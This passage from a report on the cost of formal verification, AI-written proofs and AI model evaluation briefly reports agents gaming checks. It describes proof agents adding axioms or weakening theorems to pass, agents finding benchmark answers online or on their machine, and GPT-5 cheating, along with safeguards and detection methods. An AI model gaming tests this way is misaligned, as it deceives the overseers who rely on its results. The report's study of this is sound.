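| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed system X | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Unnamed system Y | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

seL4 has the worst ratio of proof to code, but on the quadratic measure it does slightly better than SeKVM and much better than CertiKOS. Heiser warns against reading much into so few systems, and the table can't confirm the quadratic relationship either. Comparing seL4 with SeKVM gives an exponent of 1.8, while comparing it with CertiKOS gives 0.4. Different teams built these systems with different tools and proved different things.

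Heiser argues more generally that a ratio is useful for comparison only if its two quantities grow in proportion. This also applies to Dougherty's verification burden. If proof effort grows as size^2 and writing effort as size^1.1, using COCOMO II's nominal exponent, the burden grows as size^0.9. A burden of 5 at 10,000 lines would then become about 40 at 100,000 lines. A published burden should therefore be reported with the size of the program.

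### Splitting a system into modules

Engineers usually manage complexity by dividing a system into modules that they can build and check separately. Heiser shows why this could help so much with proof. Suppose that verifying a system with a specification of size S costs V = cS². If engineers split it into k equal modules that don't affect each other, each has a specification of size S/k:

cost of one module = c(S/k)² = V/k²

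cost of all k modules = k × V/k² = V/k

Ten modules would cost a tenth as much to verify as the undivided system. More importantly, if engineers keep every module at a fixed size m and add modules as the system grows, the S/m modules cost (S/m) × cm² = cmS in total. The cost then grows in proportion to size, and the quadratic relationship applies only within a module.

Heiser calls this argument vastly oversimplified. Real modules differ in size, and the largest account for most of the cost. If one of ten modules contains half the specification and the other nine share the rest equally, the total cost is 28% of the original instead of 10%.

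Modules also need interfaces, which add to the specification. Suppose the original specification has 100 units and each module needs five more to describe what it expects from the others and promises in return. With c = 1, the total cost is k(100/k + 5)²:

| Number of modules | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1, with no interface | 10,000 |
| 10 | 2,250 |
| 20 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 2,450 |
| 100 | 3,600 |

Splitting still saves a lot of work in this example, but beyond 20 modules the extra interfaces add more work than the smaller modules save. The formula also leaves out the proof that the modules together do what the whole system should, and that proof gets harder the more the modules interact.

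*Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) describes these difficulties in PikeOS, a commercial kernel used in aircraft. The team's tool treated each function as a module with its own contract, and an automatic prover checked the functions one at a time. Individual functions were simple, but many of them worked on the same data, so effort still didn't grow in proportion to the number of modules. Choosing the contracts became the bottleneck. A stronger contract makes a function's callers easier to verify but the function itself harder to verify, and engineers often had to consider several functions at once to find a workable balance.

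Heiser doubts that splitting seL4 into modules would greatly reduce the work of proving it correct. The designers had already moved the easily separated parts out of the kernel, and almost everything that remains is connected to everything else. However, the proven kernel can keep other programs apart. In tests on an autonomous Boeing helicopter, seL4 confined a Linux system to one section without requiring any proof about Linux, and attackers with full control of that system couldn't break out.

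A compiler is much easier to divide. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified with the proof assistant now called Rocq, translates a program in a series of passes. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour, and if every pass preserves it, so does the whole series. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) reports about three person-years of work and 42,000 lines, of which 14% were the compiler's algorithms and 76% were proof. That is between five and six lines of proof per line of code, compared with 19 for seL4. By Heiser's argument, the two ratios don't show which team was more efficient, but CompCert does show that proofs of separate parts can be combined with little effort when the parts interact only through their inputs and outputs.

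### Proving again after a change

The seL4 team recorded how much work several changes to the kernel took, including the repairs to its proof:

| Change to seL4 | Effort to implement | Effort to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | 1 day | under 1 person-week |
| Faster route for messages between programs | no figure | 5 person-months |
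| Redesigned scheduler | no figure | 9 person-months |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | no figure | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much re-proving a change requires. The reply permissions affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% of the original proof effort, because they broke invariants that many other parts of the proof relied on. The last change in the table altered 12% of the existing prototype and added another 37%, but most of the new features left the old invariants intact, and re-proving took only 32% of the effort already invested.

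In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that people trust mathematical theorems because mathematicians read, teach and reuse the proofs, and that nobody would do this with long, tedious proofs about programs. They also saw no reason to expect that verifying a modified program would be any easier than verifying the original. Proof assistants largely answer the argument about readers, since software now checks every step, though people still need to read the specification. The seL4 figures count against the argument about modifications, because every recorded change took far less work than starting again. That argument still has some force for changes that affect the whole system, since six changes like the reply permissions would together take as much work as the original proof.

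Re-proving also affects what engineers are willing to change. By 2014, the fastest unverified version of seL4 could pass a message in 188 processor cycles, while the verified version needed 227, partly because the team didn't think every small optimisation was worth the proof work. The PikeOS researchers at first updated their copy of the code whenever the product changed, but later stopped because this took too much time from the verification. The seL4 proofs have grown to a million lines and cover three processor architectures, according to *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*.

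### Extrapolating to larger systems

Matichuk expects that a verified system with 100,000 lines of code would need tens of millions of lines of proof. If effort grows with the square of code size, seL4's 11 person-years would become 1,100, which would be impractical. With COCOMO II's exponent of 1.1, they would become about 140, which would be a large but feasible project.

The quadratic result is good evidence for the higher figure only if the larger system is as interconnected as seL4 and the engineers want to prove similar properties with similar tools. Even then it is an extrapolation, because the study compared lemmas within projects. Nobody has used the same method to prove whole systems of 10,000, 100,000 and a million lines and compared the effort. Better automation could also reduce the effort at every size without changing the exponent. Matichuk, for example, developed Eisbach,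 a language that lets engineers automate repetitive proof steps, and used it to shorten some of the seL4 proofs.

In general, size can't determine how much effort a proof takes. Matichuk points out that a very short program can encode Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. A program with 100,000 complicated lines would be trivial to verify if it returned before running any of them. The quadratic pattern describes ordinary software, where most of the work is checking many fairly simple properties across many parts.

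For AI oversight, the result is most useful for estimating the effort needed to formally verify the conventional software around a model, such as the code that restricts what an agent can access. It gives developers a strong reason to keep that code small or divide it into parts that barely interact. A trained model has neither the definitions that Matichuk and colleagues counted nor the modules that could reduce the effort, so the result doesn't imply that overseeing a model ten times as large takes 100 times the effort. The measured link between lines of proof and working hours applies only to proofs written by people, and AI models can now write many proofs themselves.

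## Formal proof written by AI

An AI agent proposes a proof, and a proof assistant either accepts it or reports where it fails. If it fails, the agent repairs it and tries again. In 2026, agents working this way proved thousands of results about software. They have lowered the cost of a proof, but it is less clear whether they have changed how that cost grows with the size of the program.

### Propose, check, repair

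*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system that gives a general coding agent a file containing a lemma without its proof. The agent reads the definitions and earlier lemmas in the file and writes a complete proof, which the proof assistant Rocq then checks one step at a time. If a step fails, Aria gives the agent the line number, the error message and the goal still open at that point.

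Suppose the lemma states that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", and the agent tries to prove Q by citing the assumption P. Rocq rejects the step with an error message showing that the agent cited the wrong assumption and still has to prove Q. The agent can retry up to 30 times, and it keeps the whole conversation so it can avoid repeating failed ideas. Some proof steps run forever without producing an error, so Aria stops any step after 300 seconds and reports the timeout too.

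Kan and colleagues removed the proofs from the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs, and had Aria, an AI system, prove the lemmas again. A single lemma there can take an expert days. Aria proved all 4,257 in about 380 hours of model time, with an average of 321 seconds per lemma and a maximum of 4.7 hours. It proved 79% of them at the first attempt. The model may have seen the published Iris proofs during training, but Kan and colleagues reply that Aria's proofs differ from those, apart from trivial one-line proofs. Aria also proved 72 lemmas that had no earlier proof in Lean, although Rocq versions of those files already existed.

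A proof assistant rejects invalid proofs whoever writes them, so nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning. But an agent can pass the check without proving the original theorem. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents did this on hard problems by adding an axiom or weakening the theorem.

Simple safeguards prevent this. Aria blocks edits that add axioms or mark an unfinished proof as accepted, and checks that no lemma has disappeared. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system built at Amazon Web Services. EasyProver freezes the file up to the end of the theorem's statement. A separate program then compiles the finished file and lists the axioms it uses. These checks ensure that the agent proves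 the statement it received, but they don't show whether that statement is the right one.

### What a proof costs

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong et al., 2026) estimates the cost of proving the seL4 kernel with AI. By its count, the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of C have about 70,000 proof goals, or about 140,000 over the project's history, because engineers often revised the statements. An agent called AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem on several benchmarks. At that price, proving seL4's goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, or about $90 to $180 per line of C. The seL4 team calculated that building and proving the kernel by hand cost $362 per line.

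These figures cover different work. The AI estimate leaves out the design and the code, and it assumes someone has already stated every goal, including the invariants that took most of the effort in seL4's first refinement. An agent given only the code and the specification would have to find those invariants itself.

The $12.60 is also a weak basis for the estimate, because it comes from other problems. AxProverBase proved only 54% of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in mathematics. If it failed as often on seL4 and spent as much on its failures, each finished proof would cost about $23, and the total would be $1.6 million to $3.3 million. Xu and colleagues also list what other agents cost, and Yao and colleagues report costs for their own system, CoCo-Prover:

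| System | Task | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo-Prover | Proof goals from C and Why3 programs | $0.41 to $2.18, depending on the model |
| AxProverBase | Average over several benchmarks | $12.60 |
| Numina Lean Agent | 2025 Putnam competition | Budget of about $50, up to $1,000 for the hardest |
| Aleph | PutnamBench | $68 |
| Archon | Research-level mathematics | $975 |

At CoCo-Prover's prices, proving seL4's goals would cost between $29,000 and $306,000. That range is probably too low, because the prices cover only the goals that CoCo-Prover solved. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it solved 268 of 300 goals for $241. The main evaluation allowed up to $30 per problem, so the 32 failures could have added as much as $960.

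Some direct evidence comes from seL4. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own machines, on about 200,000 explained steps from seL4 proofs. Their system, AutoReal, then proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems kept out of its training data. It writes each whole proof without consulting the proof assistant along the way, but it receives the definitions and supporting lemmas that the theorem needs. A cheap model can therefore prove about half of these theorems once people have written those definitions and lemmas. The other half could cost far more than the average to prove, and the estimate by Xu and colleagues depends heavily on how much more.

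Writing proofs with an AI agent is expensive partly because the agent resends the conversation so far each time it uses a tool. Xu and colleagues built an agent that edits the proof as a tree in which each step includes its remaining goal, so the model doesn't need separate requests to look up line numbers and open goals. On problems that both agents solved, Amazon's Isabelle Agent cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much as theirs.

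CoCo-Prover saves money by choosing a method for each goal. It tries ordinary automation first, which requires no model call. If that fails, it can ask a model for a direct proof, propose a helper lemma that several goals can share, or review a failed attempt and back out of it. Yao and colleagues compare costs only on problems that both systems solved, because an agent that gives up early spends less. With GPT-5.6-Terra, CoCo-Prover cost 30.9% less than the strongest competitor on one benchmark, but only 1.3% less on another. The choice of model affected cost more. On a third benchmark, CoCo-Prover solved all 189 problems with either model, for $245 with GPT-5.6-Terra and $80 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

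A larger computing budget also yields more proofs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis by Yao (2026), GPT-5.4 proved 95.0% of 423 program specifications when allowed 50 model calls for each. But problems differ so much that a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a high score on another. EasyProver settled 597 of 600 goals of the kind in the table's first row, but proved only 52.7% of 2,000 statements about translated Rust programs within half an hour each. On Vero, a benchmark of whole code repositories, CoCo-Prover completed at most 26 of 43 tasks.

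### Has the growth rate changed?

A lower price need not mean a lower scaling exponent. To detect a change in the exponent, researchers need proofs of the same kind of system at different sizes. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) provides a small example.

SafeJIT is a JavaScript engine with a just-in-time compiler, which generates machine code while a program runs. Attackers often target such compilers because a wrong assumption in the generated code can corrupt memory. Its Lean proof shows that no input crashes the engine, within a model of the processor and Linux. The proof doesn't show that the engine computes the right answers. AI agents wrote the engine and the proof in four weeks, guided by one researcher.

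Ebner reports 45 lines of Lean per line of C for the first version and about 75 for the final one. The first version ran only on RISC-V processors, however, while the final count includes a second proof for x86-64 processors. Most of the C code is common to both, so it counts once, but the agents had to prove its compiled form separately for each processor. Ebner's line counts make it possible to separate the two:

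| Version | Lines of C | Lines of Lean | Lean per line of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, RISC-V | about 4,400 | about 194,000 | about 44 |
| Final, RISC-V | 5,413 | 220,821 | 41 |
| Final, x86-64 | 5,100 | 263,815 | 52 |
| Final, both | 6,476 | 484,636 | 75 |

Comparing the first row with the last gives an exponent of

ln(484,636 / 194,000) / ln(6,476 / 4,400) ≈ 2.4

which looks like quadratic growth or worse. Comparing the two RISC-V rows gives

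ln(220,821 / 194,000) / ln(5,413 / 4,400) ≈ 0.6

So on the same processor, the proof grew more slowly than the code. Ebner writes that the proof grew fastest with the compiler optimisations added after the first version. These optimisations may well have needed more proof than the code around them, but they can't explain the rise to 75, because the x86-64 version lacks them and still has the longer proof.

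An exponent of 0.6 isn't good evidence that AI proofs avoid the quadratic growth seen in human proofs either. The C code grew by only 23%, and some of the Lean, such as the descriptions of processor instructions, is needed even for a very small engine. If this fixed part is large, the total grows slowly at first. The line count also includes about 57,000 generated lines in the final RISC-V proof, and proof length is only a proxy for cost. Researchers would need to compare the tokens spent at several code sizes, over a much wider range.

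Aria's results show that less time per lemma need not mean less time in total. Iris's Lean port splits the same material into 72 small lemmas instead of 49 larger ones. Aria took an average of 97 seconds for each small lemma and 149 for each larger one, but about two hours in total for each set. The comparison isn't a clean test of splitting because the proof assistants also differed.

SafeJIT's totals still show how much work the project took. The agents read 8.4 billion tokens and wrote 71 million, or about 11,000 written tokens per line of C. The average request sent the model about 106,000 tokens and got fewer than 1,000 back. About 97% of the input was text that the system had cached from earlier requests, and Xu and colleagues try to reduce this repetition. The work took 196 hours of model time, while an agent wrote the first version of the engine in less than two hours. The 196 hours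 include some later coding, but the verification burden was still probably in the tens or around 100, much higher than seL4's 5 to 9.

Human effort was tiny by comparison. The researcher wrote 182 prompts totaling about 17,000 characters, and 68 of them were variants of "please continue". A few prompts mattered a great deal. For example, on the fifth day the researcher noticed that the agents weren't using separation logic, a standard method for reasoning about memory, and the agents had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof to use it. The researcher needed to read only the theorem, the axioms and the assumptions about the processor and the operating system, and could skip the rest of the proof.

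### Which problems of scale AI eases

Donaldson separates four reasons why formal methods have been hard to apply to large software, and expects AI to help with three of them.

The first is the length of proofs. Models are good at suggesting proofs and invariants, and increasingly good at repairing a proof after the program changes. In SafeJIT, for example, the agents added objects, memory management and compiler optimisations after the first proof, then extended the proof to cover them.

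Building and maintaining tools has been another obstacle. Real programming languages have awkward features that research prototypes ignore, and few academics want to spend years supporting those features. AI makes prototypes much easier to build, but Donaldson is unsure whether it will do the same for high-quality software that has to last. In the SafeJIT project, agents made a formal model of x86-64 usable in Lean for the first time, working around ten bugs in the translation software.

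AI can also let more people and agents work on a proof. Donaldson had no experience with Lean before using AI to complete a sizeable proof in it. Agents can divide the work if someone first describes what each function must do. Once SafeJIT's agents had written these descriptions for x86-64, about six agents at a time finished the remaining proofs in three days.

Donaldson is less optimistic about automatic searches through a system's states. The number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, as combinations of settings do in testing, and a language model can't change that. The model can help in limited ways, such as by adjusting a solver's settings when a harmless edit to the program makes an automatic proof fail.

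One might object that finding proofs is also intractable in general, and AI does it well anyway. Donaldson suspects that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving a worst-case search problem. This is plausible because a good invariant covers every state at once, so there is no need to check them one by one. If so, agents could avoid some state searches by writing proofs instead, but systems without such a convenient argument would still take a lot of computation to check.

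### When the statement is already settled

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether their solutions always stay smooth was a famous open problem. By OpenAI's own account, its AI took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it. Formalising and checking therefore added about 19% to the discovery time. These hours can't be converted into a price without knowing how much computing each stage used.

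Software proofs would likely add more than 19% to the effort of writing the software. The first 88 hours had already produced a mathematical argument, and the remaining work was to put it in a form a machine could check. A programmer who finishes a program usually has no such argument to translate.

The problem also had a settled statement. The Clay Mathematics Institute published an official version in 2000, and mathematicians know what would count as an answer. Someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the official version, but only once, because the problem won't change. Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do, and users keep asking for changes.

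### What specifications still cost

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, measured how much difference a correct specification makes. They wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues in Python projects and had Claude Opus 4.8 fix the issues under different conditions. An issue counted as resolved if the fix passed hidden tests:

| What the agent received | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
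| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The agent did better when it was given a correct specification, but not when it wrote its own. Some of the gain came from learning where to make the fix, but the specification still helped by an average of 6.9 percentage points more than the location alone.

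The hidden tests were also too lenient. Models auditing the accepted fixes found that many behaved differently from the known correct fix on some inputs. The success rate with the issue alone fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the fixes that had passed every test were flawed.

One of the 500 issues shows how a specification can be too weak. A plotting library cut off part of a chart because it computed the chart's boundaries incorrectly. An obvious specification, that every point must lie inside the boundaries, would accept a program that always draws an enormous box. Ma and colleagues therefore also required each side of the box to touch at least one point.

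When Claude wrote specifications from the issues, only 56% passed an audit. The most common flaw, found in 42.5% of them, was covering only part of the behaviour the issue required. Of the specifications for unresolved issues, 92% failed the audit, as did about half of those for resolved issues. A proof that a fix meets a specification the agent wrote is therefore weak evidence that the fix is complete.

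Proof attempts can expose only some of these errors. EasyProver refuted nine of the 600 goals mentioned earlier, which showed that those nine were false as written. But if a specification requires too little, the proof succeeds, often more easily, so a better prover will not reveal the flaw. Specifications that require too little were the most common flaw that Ma and colleagues found.

Their own specifications needed extensive checking, even though the average fix changed only two functions and 14 lines. The correct program had to satisfy the specification, and both the original faulty program and slightly altered versions had to violate it. Their system also compared its model of each program with the real code on at least 100,000 inputs, and several AI auditors looked for mistakes. All this relied on a known correct fix, which a developer facing a new issue doesn't have.

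Assumptions about the outside world need the same scrutiny. At one point, SafeJIT had a valid proof that relied on two false assumptions, one about where Linux can place memory and the other about when newly written code becomes visible to a RISC-V processor. An agent based on a different model found both within minutes when the researcher asked it to look for unrealistic assumptions. After Ebner's agents corrected the assumptions, the old proof failed, and they had to change the engine. Having a second model review the assumptions is cheap, but it may not find every such error.

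Donaldson also calls for careful review and testing of specifications, and is now working on one of the easier cases, software that runs language models. Its specification is unusually clear because a model's next token is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A proof could show that the software computes this function correctly, but not that the resulting answer is honest or safe.

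If agents write the proofs, human effort will depend mainly on how much specification people have to read. Reviewers in the older studies still found most defects in code when reading 200 lines an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 25 hours to read seL4's 4,900-line abstract specification, compared with 825 hours for its 165,000 lines of proof. Specification size grew almost in proportion to code size within seL4, so the specification for a similar system ten times as large might take about 250 hours to review. That is probably too low, because a line of specification can be harder to understand than a line of code, and reviewers can't notice a missing requirement unless they know what the users need.

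## What it costs to evaluate an AI model

Nobody has written a formal specification for most of what people want from an AI model, so developers and outside testers rely mainly on evaluations. Many use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks that different models attempt. Up to five parts of an evaluation cost money:

| Part | When testers pay for it | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Building tasks | Once per benchmark | The number of tasks and how realistic and original they need to be |
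| Timing human experts | Once per benchmark | Hours per task, hourly pay, experts per task and how often they fail |
| Running the model | For every model and every repeat | Steps per task, tokens per step and the price of a token |
| Grading | For every attempt | Whether a program can check the result |
| Reading transcripts | For every attempt that someone examines | The transcript's length and whether a person or a model reads it |

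Testers can skip the second part if they only want to compare models with each other. They need it to express a model's ability in human working time.

### Tasks and human experts

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is known for measuring their "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes on about half its attempts, measured by how long they take people. METR pays people to do the tasks so it can time them.

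METR spent more than $150,000 on these human baselines, not counting infrastructure and task bounties, according to a comment by one of the original paper's authors under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The paper used 170 tasks, so the baselines alone cost about $900 per task. METR's David Rein said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that creating the tasks was even more expensive and difficult than timing people on them.

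The cost of the baselines is easy to calculate:

cost = tasks × experts per task × hours per task × hourly pay

Setting baselines for 100 tasks, with three experts per task each paid $100 an hour, costs $240,000 if each task takes 8 hours and $1.2 million if each takes 40 hours. On this formula, cost is proportional to task length, an exponent of 1.

The real exponent is probably higher. According to Rein, longer tasks need more specialised people, who charge more and fail more often. Failed attempts cost money too, but METR averages only the successful ones. Suppose experts complete 80% of their attempts at 8-hour tasks and 50% at 40-hour tasks, and a failure takes as long as a success. Three successes then take an average of 3.75 attempts at the shorter tasks and six at the longer ones. The total costs become $300,000 and $2.4 million, which gives an exponent of about 1.3.

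The right hourly rate is also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR staff member estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million. That is about $300 an hour, six times METR's minimum. Recruitment may be a bigger limit than money. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs to do them.

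METR estimates the human time for some tasks instead of measuring it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives reasons to distrust these estimates. METR's estimate for the contributor's own task relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the reported hours were higher. METR's data also listed 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard version. Removing all the estimated tasks barely changed METR's overall trend, possibly because models failed nearly all of them at the time. As models start to complete long tasks, errors in the estimates will matter more.

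### Running the model

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts used about 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, breaks down the leaderboard's costs by benchmark, and *CFAgentBench* (2026) gives figures for a newer one:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of evaluating one agent |
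|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | Median $22, maximum $180 |
| GAIA (questions that require web searches) | 165 | Median $140, maximum $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version (software faults) | 50 | Median $163, maximum $1,600 |
| CFAgentBench (construction finance) | 40, with five attempts at each | $0.78–$2.98 for open-weight models, an estimated $12–$57 for Claude models |

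On SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running SWE-bench Multimodal once cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models.

Longer tasks can become disproportionately expensive because many agents, like the proof-writing ones, resend the whole conversation at every step. This is why about 97% of the tokens in CFAgentBench were input. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 10-step task uses 55,000 input tokens and a 100-step task uses about 5 million, or 92 times as many. Providers cache recently processed text and charge less for it. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens, or $0.50 if they are cached. Caching makes long conversations much cheaper, but the repeated text still grows with the square of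 the number of steps.

METR's data doesn't show this growth. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…* compares the cost of running a model with the cost of paying a person for the same task. It finds that the ratio isn't higher for longer tasks, so running costs grew roughly in proportion to human time. But the analysis covers only successful attempts, and testers also pay for failures. The paper also finds that time horizons still doubled about every three months when spending on each task was limited to 1/32 of the human cost. For a 40-hour task at $100 an hour, that limit is $125. Three human baselines for the same task would cost $12,000, as much as about 96 model attempts at that limit.

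Open-ended tasks have no natural stopping point, so testers have to choose a budget. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model and let them spend up to $10,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That would buy about 67 hours of human work at the $150 an hour METR assumed.

Evaluation can also use far more computing than the work it evaluates. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that repeatedly rewrites an AI agent's instructions and tests the result. In one run with 100 test cases, diagnosing failures, proposing a change and reviewing it used about 15,000 tokens. Running the test cases used about 45 million, or 3,000 times as many, and took up most of the 14-minute cycle. At the Claude Opus 4.6 prices in *TraceBench*, 45 million tokens of uncached input would cost $225, and the other 15,000 tokens would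 cost at most 38 cents. Wahi has complete figures for only this run and treats the ratio as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The ratio would be much lower for an improvement that required training a new model.

### Grading and reading transcripts

A program can check a numerical answer or run a set of software tests for almost nothing, but work that passes isn't always good. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Rein labelled many dozens of attempts at SWE-bench tasks over a couple of weeks to learn whether the tests had rejected correct solutions or accepted bad ones.

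Human grading would make up most of the cost of many agent benchmarks. If a grader paid $100 an hour needs half an hour per attempt, each attempt costs $50 to grade, which is 27 times the leaderboard's average cost of running one. Grading all 21,730 attempts this way would cost about $1.1 million.

Reading the full transcripts would take even longer. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 125,000 hours to read the leaderboard's 2.5 billion tokens. Much of that text is probably repeated, but reading even a tenth of it would take more than six person-years.

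Kapoor and colleagues therefore used language models to search the transcripts from four benchmarks. They found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online and others that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one scaffold had leaked test data to the agent, so they had to discard results they had already paid for. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating.

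Cheating can badly distort a score. One of Wahi's agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases after finding stored answers on its computer, but only 68.1% without access to them. Wahi noticed the cheating because the agent had passed a faulty case that no agent could pass without cheating. Deliberately adding such a case is much cheaper than reading every transcript, but it only catches agents that copy the answer to that case.

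### Gaps in the published costs

The most detailed public figures are for running the models, which is often the cheapest part of an evaluation. Kapoor et al. and Ndzomga report only the fees for using models, not the salaries of the people who built the benchmarks and testing software. Kapoor et al. say that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for this work.

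METR's spending is known mainly from a comment and an interview, and neither gives a total for building tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR what it cost to run its benchmark on each model and learned that the answer wasn't simple. Rein didn't have exact numbers either, partly because caching complicates the calculation. Ndzomga couldn't break down costs the same way for Terminal-Bench, a popular benchmark of command-line tasks, because its leaderboard gives less detail on them.

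### How many tasks a comparison needs

The number of tasks depends on how small a difference the testers want to detect. If two models have true success rates of p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of tasks for each model is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives testers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. The table uses this constant to compare a model that succeeds half the time with a better one on the same tasks. It uses the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt and three 8-hour baselines per task at $100 an hour.

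| Success rates | Tasks | Running both models | Human baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | $330 | $216,000 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | $1,400 | $924,000 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | $5,700 | $3.7 million |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | $36,000 | $23.5 million |

Halving the difference between two models quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. But the formula assumes the two models' results are independent. Testing both on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed, because a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. For example, if only the better model solves 15% of the tasks and only the weaker one solves another 5%, about 150 tasks are enough to detect the 10-point difference, instead of 385.

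Many agent benchmarks are small. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Repeating each task reduces the noise from a model's variability between runs, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

METR made only as many tasks as it needed to keep the uncertainty in its estimates acceptable. That uncertainty is now greatest for the strongest models because the benchmark contains few very long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker saying that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like eight or 20 hours.

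Measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would require many more tasks, as the rule of three suggests. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

### How long a benchmark stays useful

A benchmark saturates, or stops distinguishing between models, once they solve nearly all of it. The cost of creating one is therefore best measured per month of useful life. A $1 million benchmark costs about $17,000 a month if it lasts five years and $83,000 a month if it lasts one.

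MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was useful for measuring the best models for about three years. The best model scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can't rise much above 93%.

FrontierMath was much harder but didn't last as long. When the research group Epoch AI tested several traditional language models on FrontierMath's mathematics problems, the best solved less than 2%, according to Scientific American. During 2025, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it was 94% by September 2026.

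In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and was still more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters. Anyone budgeting on that forecast would have expected several years of use from the benchmark and got about one. Todd's explanation is that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A benchmark on which models score very low may therefore be much closer to saturation than it looks.

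Human baselines for such a benchmark also take a lot of labor. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about 40 people in eight teams worked for 4.5 hours on 23 of the 300 questions. That is about 180 person-hours, and at the same rate the full set would take about 2,350.

METR's original benchmark lasted about as long as Todd forecast. METR published its results in March 2025, and a year later Cotra described the benchmark as nearly saturated. The baselines therefore cost at least $12,500 for each month the benchmark was useful, not counting any spending on tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

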